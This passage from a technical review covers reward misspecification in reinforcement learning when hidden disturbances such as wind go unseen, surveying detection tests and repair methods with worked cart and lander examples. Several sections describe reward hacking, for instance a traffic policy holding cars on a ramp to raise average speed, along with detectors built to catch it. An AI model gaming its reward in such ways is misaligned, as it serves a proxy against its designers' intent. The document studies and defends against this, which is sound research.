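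In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) moved to Lunar Lander, where 11 other practitioners tuned eight reward weights. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better flight in 148 pairs of videos, giving priority to landings on the pad. Participants saw 15 of the pairs. All of them also saw the returns of both flights in every pair, updated after each change of weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

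The researchers then trained policies on each participant's final reward. Policies from participants who had the coefficient touched the pad with at least one leg in 63 per cent of flights, compared with 20 per cent for the other group ($p = 0.042$, one-sided). Participants with the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less workload, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

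The difference is large but comes from very few people. The group without the coefficient had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, as would happen if one of the five rewards worked every time and the other four never did. One more success in that group could have removed much of the difference. Neither study set out to hide a disturbance from the expert, so they provide evidence that the coefficient helps with tuning, but not that it detects hidden wind.

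### When the person cannot see the disturbance

In the cart example, the evaluator ranked the controllers by distance and didn't need to know about the force. Suppose the evaluator also sees a display of motor power. The controller with integral action holds the cart on the mark with a constant push of −1, for no visible reason. An evaluator who mistakes this for a fault might rank that controller last and still rank the other two by distance.

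This is the same ranking that the original, misspecified reward gives, so that reward's score rises from −1/3 to 1 and it passes the test. The score of the reward that penalises changes in the command falls from 1 to −1/3. A designer who trusted the test would therefore choose the misspecified reward over the corrected one.

Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. With a hidden disturbance, the preferences may reflect the person's beliefs perfectly, but those beliefs are wrong. Asking the same person again, or more people who watch the same display, won't reveal the error, though telling them about the force might.

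The 2026 paper also introduces a way to learn a reward by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient, called Soft-TAC:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big].$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in returns. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as $\alpha$ grows without limit, wrong answers don't change which candidate reward scores best, provided that some candidate fits all the correct answers and the person is wrong less than half the time on every pair. A hidden wind can easily break the second condition, because an evaluator who always mistakes a necessary lean for sloppy flying is wrong every time on pairs where that mistake decides the answer.

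### Departures from a trusted policy

The last test starts with an approved policy and looks for others that earn more reward but behave differently. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to do this systematically. They built nine misspecified rewards, called proxies, for traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and compared each with a true reward they also wrote.

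In five of the nine cases, policies with more capacity eventually earned less true reward. In four, the drop was sudden. One traffic controller was supposed to shorten commutes, but its proxy reward was average speed. Small networks let cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones held the merging cars on the ramp, which kept the many cars already on the highway moving fast.

In most of the tasks they examined, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even where training went wrong, so a good correlation over recorded flights is only weak evidence that the proxy is safe to train on. In the COVID task, more accurate observations tended to lower the true reward slightly while the proxy reward stayed about the same. This is consistent with the earlier point that a wind sensor can help a lander follow a bad reward more closely.

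One of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by their true reward. To identify the problematic ones, each detector compared an unknown policy's action distributions with those of a trusted policy in the states the unknown policy visited. The detectors measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, then took the mean or the range over the run. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a problematic policy gets a higher score than an acceptable one, which would be 50 per cent with random guessing.

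| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
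| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did badly on at least one task, and nobody could have known in advance which detector to use. Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies found. These scores overstate how well the detectors worked. On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824 at their best thresholds, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

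A hidden disturbance causes a further difficulty, because the trusted policy may have been approved when no disturbance was present. Suppose someone approved the cart's regulator before the force appeared. At the mark, integral action commands −1 where the regulator would command 0. At its resting point of 1, the memoryless policy commands −0.5 where the regulator would command −0.12. A detector that used only the distance between commands would therefore give integral action, which is acceptable, a higher suspicion score than the memoryless policy, which is not.

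Including the return helps here because only the memoryless policy combines different behaviour with a higher return than the regulator's; integral action has a lower return. In general, though, a policy that is genuinely better than the trusted one will also have a higher return and act differently, so an alarm is a reason to examine the flights and the recorded disturbance before deciding anything.

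### Automatic detectors and stress tests

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors to find signs of reward hacking, such as a gap between the proxy and the true objective or an unusual sequence of actions. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4 per cent of the alarms were correct (precision), and the detectors found 81.7 per cent of the episodes with reward hacking (recall).

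Experts had judged that the agent exploited a flaw in its reward, known as reward hacking, in 21.3 per cent of these episodes. The figures therefore imply false alarms in about 6 per cent of the other episodes. If only 2 per cent of a team's flights involved reward hacking and the detectors worked equally well on them, nearly four in five alarms would be false. Wind could cause more false alarms, because a craft that flies correctly in it may fire its engines in unusual sequences.

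Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors that contributed most also need the true objective. For the lander, someone has to record where each craft landed, and a team with that record can already check the expectations directly. A smaller concern is that the paper gives the AUROC of the combined detectors as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another.

An evaluator stress test examines the score instead of the policy. A tester changes something that shouldn't affect the judgement, such as the camera angle, and checks whether the score changes. The tester can also change something that should matter, such as where the craft lands, while keeping the rest of the flight as similar as possible. To test for a hidden disturbance, the tester can show an evaluator the same lean twice, once with the wind displayed and once without. If the judgement changes, earlier judgements made without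 the display are suspect. If it doesn't, the evaluator may be indifferent to the lean or not have understood the display.

### Knox's checks

A designer can find some faults before training anything. Bradley Knox and colleagues list eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Failing any of the first four indicates a problem with the reward:

1. Does the reward include hints about how to act, without a proven method for adding them safely?
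2. Does it rank two trajectories against a clear human consensus?
3. Does it accept more or less risk than people would?
4. Does a learned policy show bad behaviour that the reward encourages?

The other four checks cover missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task. Failing any of these is only a warning.

The second check applies the ranking test to a single pair of trajectories. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher return.

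For the third check, one takes a safe outcome $B$, a successful gamble $C$ and a failed gamble $A$, and finds the probability of success $p$ at which the reward is indifferent:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A).$$

None of the nine driving rewards required safer driving than the estimated record of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The check can also expose too much caution. The earlier landing example gave 100 points for the pad, 60 for open ground and −100 for tipping over. Its indifference point is 0.8, so the reward favours trying for the pad only if more than 80 per cent of attempts succeed. The agent without a wind sensor could manage 75 per cent, and the person needed only 70 per cent to prefer trying. A designer can find this fault with a few lines of arithmetic, but only if they know what success rate is possible in wind.

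The fourth check is more rigorous if the designer changes the bad trajectory only enough to remove the bad behaviour, then compares the returns of the two versions. For example, a lander that came down beside the pad would instead continue to the pad. The designer has to compute the edited flight in the same wind, because a windless simulator would underestimate the fuel it needs, and the check could then miss a faulty reward.

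Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, add evidence on trial and error. Experts designed rewards for a small task in which an agent has to find food and water, and 68 per cent overfitted their reward to their learning algorithm. When the food and water were 15 steps apart instead of five, 53 per cent had written rewards whose optimal policies did poorly. Wind can expose the same fault, although the change in distance was not itself a hidden disturbance.

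Knox also advises keeping the true reward separate from any hints and plotting both returns during training. If the return with hints keeps rising while the true return falls, the hints are causing the problem. This test works only if the reward treated as true is still correct under the disturbance.

People have to do most of these checks themselves. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no automatic framework for validating rewards and considers it impractical to check by hand for every unintended incentive in a task as complex as driving.

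### The tests side by side

| Test | Data needed | Who must see the disturbance | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | States, commands and the designer's model | Nobody | A sensor fault, or a force too small to matter to the reward | A force that averages out, or one already present in the detector's training data |
| Behaviour against expectations | Flights in many conditions and a record of outcomes | The tester, who sets or records it | An expectation that no controller could meet in that wind | A disturbance that nobody tested |
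| Ranking | Trajectories, their returns and a person's ranking | The person who ranks them, if it affects their judgement | A disagreement about two bad flights, or a ranking by someone misled | A set without the behaviour that the reward favours most |
| Departure from a trusted policy | Returns, and both policies' actions in the same states | Whoever approved the trusted policy | A better policy, or a correct response to wind | A bad policy whose actions resemble the trusted ones |
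| Automatic detectors | Rewards, actions and a measure of the true objective | Whoever defines that objective or labels the episodes | Unusual but correct flying | A fault that the stated objective also leaves out |
| Stress tests | Pairs of recordings that differ in one respect | The tester, who adds or removes it | A change that affects more than the tester intended | A feature that nobody thought of changing |
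| Knox's checks | The reward function and a few chosen trajectories | The designer, who chooses the trajectories | A warning about a harmless feature of the reward | A fault that appears only in wind |

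## Correcting the reward or recovering the intention

If the reward is at fault, a team can either correct it or set it aside and work out what the designer expected. If the reward is sound but the policy is weak, the team should change the training. Telling the designer about the disturbance addresses the cause of the bad reward and makes the designer's answers to later questions more reliable.

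### Asking which states matter

Mechergui and Sreedharan turned their definitions into an algorithm that uses the written reward as evidence of what the designer expected and never maximises it under the true dynamics. The algorithm handles two kinds of expectation: that the agent has some chance of visiting each goal state, and that it never visits a forbidden state. It takes the designer's model, the true dynamics and the reward as input, but no list of goal or forbidden states.

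If the reward works in the designer's model, every optimal policy there visits all the goal states and avoids all the forbidden ones. A state that some optimal policy visits therefore can't be forbidden, and a state that some optimal policy skips can't be a goal. To check whether a state $s_i$ could be forbidden, a linear program looks for the optimal policy that visits it most:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \alpha \sum_a x(s_i,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) = V^*.$$

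The frequencies $x$ obey the designer's dynamics, $V^*$ is the maximum reward sum under those dynamics, and $\alpha$ is any positive number. If even this policy never visits $s_i$, the state might be forbidden. A second program searches for an optimal policy that never visits $s_i$. If none exists, the state might be a goal.

A third program switches to the true dynamics and looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and no possibly forbidden state. The policy may break these rules, but the program minimises the total amount by which it does so. If that total is zero, the agent has its policy and doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, it asks the designer about a state where the policy broke a rule, for example "do I need to avoid this?" A yes makes the rule binding, and a no removes it. The algorithm repeats this until it finds a policy, shows that none exists or runs out of states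 to ask about. (As printed, the rule for goals only requires a frequency of at least zero, which every policy meets. It must mean above zero.)

Suppose the cart from the worked example starts on the mark, and its positions and commands lie on a grid. In the designer's model, the only optimal policy keeps the cart on the mark, so the mark is the only possible goal and every other position might be forbidden. Under the real force, a constant command of −1 keeps the cart there, and the algorithm finds this policy without querying the designer. The written reward ranks that policy below resting at 1, but the algorithm uses the reward only to infer where the designer expected the cart to be. If the motor could push no harder than 0.8, the cart couldn't rest closer to the mark than 0.4, and the designer's answers would show that no acceptable policy exists.

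The algorithm ignores effort here because its expectations cover only states. This is a mistake if the designer really does care about electricity.

For a lander, the possibly forbidden states would include a steady lean, since no optimal flight in still air contains one. In wind, the agent would have to ask the designer whether leaning is forbidden. A designer who doesn't know about the wind might well say yes, and the algorithm would then wrongly conclude that the task is impossible.

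Mechergui and Sreedharan had a program answer every question from the true lists, so they didn't test mistaken answers. They used five kinds of grid world in which the designer's model was wrong about a movable walkway, obstacles, doors between rooms, puddles or the paths through a maze. Each came in four sizes, with five random versions of each size. The table shows averages for the largest grids.

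| Task | Grid | Questions | Seconds | Expectations the baseline violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The algorithm asks few questions compared with the number of states, which is the most it could ask about. An older method that also questions the user solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The baseline in the table is a modified form of inverse reward design that gives every possible goal a high reward and every possibly forbidden state a negative one, then maximises the total. It leaves out the original method's probability distribution over true rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the original would perform. The new algorithm is guaranteed to violate no expectations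 if the designer's answers are correct, but this is not an experimental result.

The algorithm would be difficult to apply to a real craft. Dividing each of the lander's six continuous readings into ten levels and adding the two binary leg contacts gives four million states. The algorithm solves two linear programs for each state. It also accepts a policy that reaches the pad only once in a thousand flights, because it only requires a goal state's frequency to be above zero.

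### Goals the person takes for granted

The algorithm also needs to know the designer's model exactly. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement by starting from a set of models the person might have. Its method looks for bottlenecks, states that every route to the goal passes through.

In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to walk through the city centre and across the river. The agent knows about the metro, so it can skip both. The tourist may have wanted to see the centre but had no reason to say so. A tailwind can open a similar shortcut by letting a drone skip a charging stop it would need in still air. Nobody would think to ask for the stop, even if they also wanted an engineer to inspect the drone there.

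The method first turns every chance outcome into a separate action, which leaves the bottlenecks unchanged and reduces even an infinite set of models to a finite one. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, it gives a small reward for reaching the goal and a much larger penalty for visiting the state. If the best return is still positive, some route avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. The method then works out which combinations of bottlenecks the agent can actually visit and chooses what to ask the person so as to keep the expected number of questions low. It first asks about any bottleneck the agent can't reach, because a plan can't be safe until the person has said whether that bottleneck matters.

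On eight-by-eight grids, the method needed 3.2 questions on average in three of four environments, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6. In the fourth, both approaches took 3.2. On six-by-six grids, the differences were smaller and only marginally significant. Tulli and colleagues ran three trials per configuration with simulated users and suggest user studies as a next step.

The set of possible models still has to be fairly narrow. For almost any state, one can invent a model in which every route passes through it, so allowing every conceivable model would make nearly every state a possible goal. The method also covers only states the person wants the agent to visit, so it wouldn't generate questions about states to avoid.

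### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Sometimes people can't list what they expect of a flight but can recognise a good one. If their reward is mostly right, it may need only a small correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair, which keeps the written reward $\hat r$ and learns a correction $g(s,a,s')$ to add to it. The method trains a policy on the current reward, asks a person to compare the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, updates $g$ and repeats. The reference policy can be mediocre, as long as it provides a useful contrast.

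The method chooses $g$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r + g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_+)^2\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss for fitting comparisons. For pairs that the written reward already ranks as the person does, the second term keeps the correction close to zero on both trajectories. For pairs that the written reward ranks the other way, the third term keeps the correction close to zero on the preferred trajectory $\tau_+$. The method therefore tends to lower the score of the rejected trajectory instead of raising that of the preferred one. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over time, so later corrections can take other forms if the comparisons require them.

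In the cart example, suppose the reference is the controller with integral action and the correction subtracts $\lambda x^2$ from the reward. Suppose also that each round uses the smallest $\lambda$ that fits the comparisons, and that the trained policy can reach whichever resting point has the lowest cost. The cart first rests at 1 with a cost of 2 per step, while the reference costs 4. An evaluator who judges by distance prefers the reference, so the correction must subtract at least 2 at position 1. After retraining, the cart rests at 0.5. Each further round halves the distance, to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the fourth round brings the cart within the designer's limit of 0.1.

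Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and blood glucose tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, and its policies outperformed the reference. After two updates it was already well ahead in every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. The results average only three training runs. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so a repair that works at first may fail with more training.

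They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference. The proof assumes error-free comparisons that reflect how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour.

A hidden disturbance can make that assumption false. An evaluator can judge the cart by distance without knowing about the force. But the evaluator described earlier, who sees the motor's power and mistakes its steady push for a fault, would prefer the cart that rests at 1. The written reward also scores that cart higher, so the second term keeps the correction close to zero and preserves the misspecified reward. If the team had already switched to the penalty on changes in the command, the same evaluator's preferences would lead the method to lower the score for holding the cart on the mark, undoing the fix.

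The experiments don't test this, because a program generated the preferences from the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried noisier preferences, but random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, unlike a consistent misreading of the force.

One feature of the method is useful for hidden disturbances. The correction can depend on the next state, which reflects the disturbance even if nobody measures it. For the cart, $x_{t+1} - 0.5x_t$ equals the command plus the force, so a repaired cost could be

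$$c_t = x_t^2 + 4(x_{t+1} - 0.5x_t)^2.$$

This cost penalises the total push on the cart instead of the motor's share of it. In the designer's model, it is identical to the original cost. Under a constant force, the cost of resting at $x$ is $2x^2$ per step, so the best resting point is the mark. As with the penalty on changes in the command, the cart can use any amount of effort to cancel the force without being penalised for it.

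### Learning from recordings that omit the disturbance

Recorded flights can speed up training, but they can also mislead the learner. Suppose experienced pilots could see a windsock and leaned only when it was windy. A learner that had the recordings but couldn't see the windsock would find that leaning and drifting occur together, and could conclude that leaning causes drift. The wind is an unobserved confounder because it affects both the pilot's action and what happens next.

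In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) use such recordings to estimate an upper limit $\bar V(s)$ on the best return from each state:

$$\bar V(s) = \max_a \Big[P(a\mid s)\big(\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\bar V(s')\big) + \big(1-P(a\mid s)\big)\big(b + \gamma \max_{s'} \bar V(s')\big)\Big].$$

$P(a\mid s)$ is how often the demonstrator chose action $a$ in state $s$, $\tilde R$ is the average reward in the recordings, and $b$ is the largest possible reward. The recordings show what followed only when the demonstrator chose $a$, so the formula uses $b$ for the remaining cases. For example, suppose pilots leaned in 30 per cent of cases and earned 50 points on average from then on, and no flight can earn more than 100. The upper limit for leaning is then $0.3 \times 50 + 0.7 \times 100 = 85$.

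The agent then trains in the environment with an extra reward for moving to states with a higher limit. This is potential-based shaping, with $\bar V$ as the potential.

The theory requires every action to have a positive probability in every state. It also assumes that the hidden influence takes an independent value at each step, which rules out steady wind. For continuous actions, the practical algorithm makes approximations, such as replacing probabilities with densities, and so no longer guarantees an upper limit.

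Juliani and colleagues created 18 test cases from six simulated robot tasks by withholding from the learner some readings that the demonstrator had. They compared their method with ordinary training and with a recurrent network, which can use its memory to estimate the missing readings. The table shows the best average returns in four of the cases.

| Robot and missing reading | No shaping | Recurrent network | New shaping |
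|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, torso and all joint angles | 304 | 460 | 305 |
| HalfCheetah, angle of the front tip | 2,013 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Ant, forward speed | 3,084 | 994 | 3,389 |

Across all 18 cases, the median return relative to no shaping was 1.09 with the new method and 0.89 with the recurrent network. The recurrent network had the higher mean, 1.93 compared with 1.29, because it improved returns enormously in a few cases, although it reduced them in many others. Two other ways of learning a shaping reward from the same recordings did worse than no shaping on average. The hidden variables were missing readings rather than outside forces such as wind, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work when such forces are present.

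Even perfect shaping can't correct a wrong objective. With a potential $\phi$, the extra rewards over a whole flight add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = -\phi(s_0),$$

as long as $\phi$ is bounded. This depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the optimal policies as they were. In the cart example, no potential can move the best resting point onto the mark. Shaping is useful when the reward is right but the agent learns too slowly, whereas the corrections in reward repair help precisely because they don't have to cancel out.

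### Training with the disturbance

A policy may also fail because its training did not include the disturbance. The simplest remedy is to randomise the disturbance during training by drawing a new value for each episode or step.

The best gain for a policy $u = -Kx$ depends on how the force on the cart varies during training. If the force takes a new random value with mean zero at every step, the best gain is still the regulator's 0.118, so training with this noise does not teach the policy to counter a steady push. If the force instead stays constant within each episode, the best gain is 0.5, whatever the range of forces.

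In adversarial training, which Leiva-Vélez and colleagues used for their lander, a second agent chooses the disturbances. Without further restrictions, this adversary can push as hard as it is allowed to, which can keep the controller from learning anything useful. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) therefore rewards the adversary for the ratio of the controller's total cost $J_1$ to the total squared disturbance $J_2$. A stronger push raises this ratio only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared disturbance.

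They tested this on simulated carts that balance a single or a double pendulum, with 20 training runs per method. For the tests, they replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. With the double pendulum, their method had the lowest average cost at every force. At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of episodes with their method, compared with 54 to 100 per cent with five of the alternatives. At 6, which was beyond the training range, their method's figure rose to 78 per cent. A random force at every step helped more than most of the alternatives, but at a force of 2 its cost was 2.54, compared with 0.62 for their method.

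The method didn't help with the single pendulum, where ordinary training had a lower cost with no force and under the largest force. Training with randomised cart and pole masses gave the best result in the hardest test with changed masses but the worst under the largest force, so training on one kind of disturbance doesn't necessarily prepare a policy for another.

Lee and Lee point out that the ratio changes what the adversary does but not what the controller wants. Ignoring the controller's indirect effect on $J_2$, the controller's update follows

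$$\nabla_\theta \ln\frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\nabla_\theta J_1}{J_1},$$

which has the same direction as an update on the original cost.

With a gain of 0.5, the cart's position always equals the force at the previous step, and each unit of squared force adds exactly 2 to the total cost. A lower gain does worse against a constant force, and a higher one does worse against a force that keeps reversing, so 0.5 is also the best defence against an adversary that maximises the ratio of total cost to squared force. Robust training therefore improves on the regulator, but it also makes the cart follow the wrong objective more reliably, since ordinary training found the same gain with the force present and the cart still rests at 1.

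### Disturbances in a learned model

Both approaches require an engineer to identify the disturbance and simulate it, which is hard for a robot that works from camera images and handles something like an oily spatula. Such a robot can use a world model, a network that compresses images into a latent state (a list of numbers) and predicts how an action will change that state. If hidden friction sometimes makes the same action produce different results, the network learns to predict a range of outcomes.

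Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, treat this spread as evidence of the disturbance. Their method, LUCID, uses an adversary to shift the model's predictions towards failure. One limit keeps the shifted predictions close to the originals, and another excludes latent states unlike those in the training data. They set both limits using recordings held back from training. The method then trains a safety filter that overrides the robot's usual policy when a plausible bad outcome would lead to failure.

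In one simulation, a robot arm tilts a block so that a second block slides onto a third. Mass, friction and bounciness vary between attempts, and the robot can't observe them. With one task policy, the filter raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent and cut the failure rate from 54 to 19 per cent. A filter that used the model's ordinary predictions hardly helped. Without the limit on unfamiliar latent states, the adversary generated impossible accidents, and the filter became so restrictive that the robot never succeeded.

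Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. With the filter, 77 demonstrations avoided failure in every setting, compared with 10 without it. But the share of replays that completed the task rose only from 33 to 34 per cent. They report that the filter reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent on a real robot arm serving a fried egg.

Unlike adversarial training on the original cost, a safety filter can stop some of the behaviour that a bad reward encourages. It directly enforces the expectation that the robot must never enter a failure state. But someone has to label the failure states, and if the labels for a lander leave out soft landings in the field, the filter will allow them.

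### Telling the designer about the disturbance

The methods so far work around the designer's mistaken picture of the task, but correcting that picture first may be easier. If the designer's model matches the true dynamics, and the designer correctly predicts which policies are optimal, a reward that meets the expectations in that model can't be misspecified, and the conflict between the two models in Theorem 1 disappears.

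The explanation should show how the disturbance changes good behaviour. Showing how far the craft must lean to hold its place is more useful than saying "It may be windy." The designer can then stop expecting the craft to stay upright, or remove a tilt penalty that was only meant to discourage sloppy flying. For the cart, the designer needs to know how far the force moves the lowest-cost resting point, and can then change the cost function or accept the offset.

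A related idea in planning research is model reconciliation, which Tulli and colleagues trace to work from 2017. A planner explains a surprising plan by telling the person where their model differs from its own. Researchers later looked for the shortest sufficient explanation. In a control task, a system could find these differences from the residuals or by estimating the person's internal dynamics, as Reddy and colleagues did.

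The evidence that such information would help is indirect. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study suggests that information about an agent can change people's preferences, and Muslimani and colleagues' user studies suggest that feedback can improve the rewards people write. But none of these studies told people about a hidden disturbance before they wrote a reward. A direct test would give two groups of designers the same task, show the wind to only one group, and compare how often the resulting policies land on the pad in wind.

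A designer who sees only one example of the disturbance might make a new mistake by choosing an effort penalty that is low enough only for that force. The designer therefore needs to see the range of disturbances the system may encounter, including how long they last and whether they can change direction.
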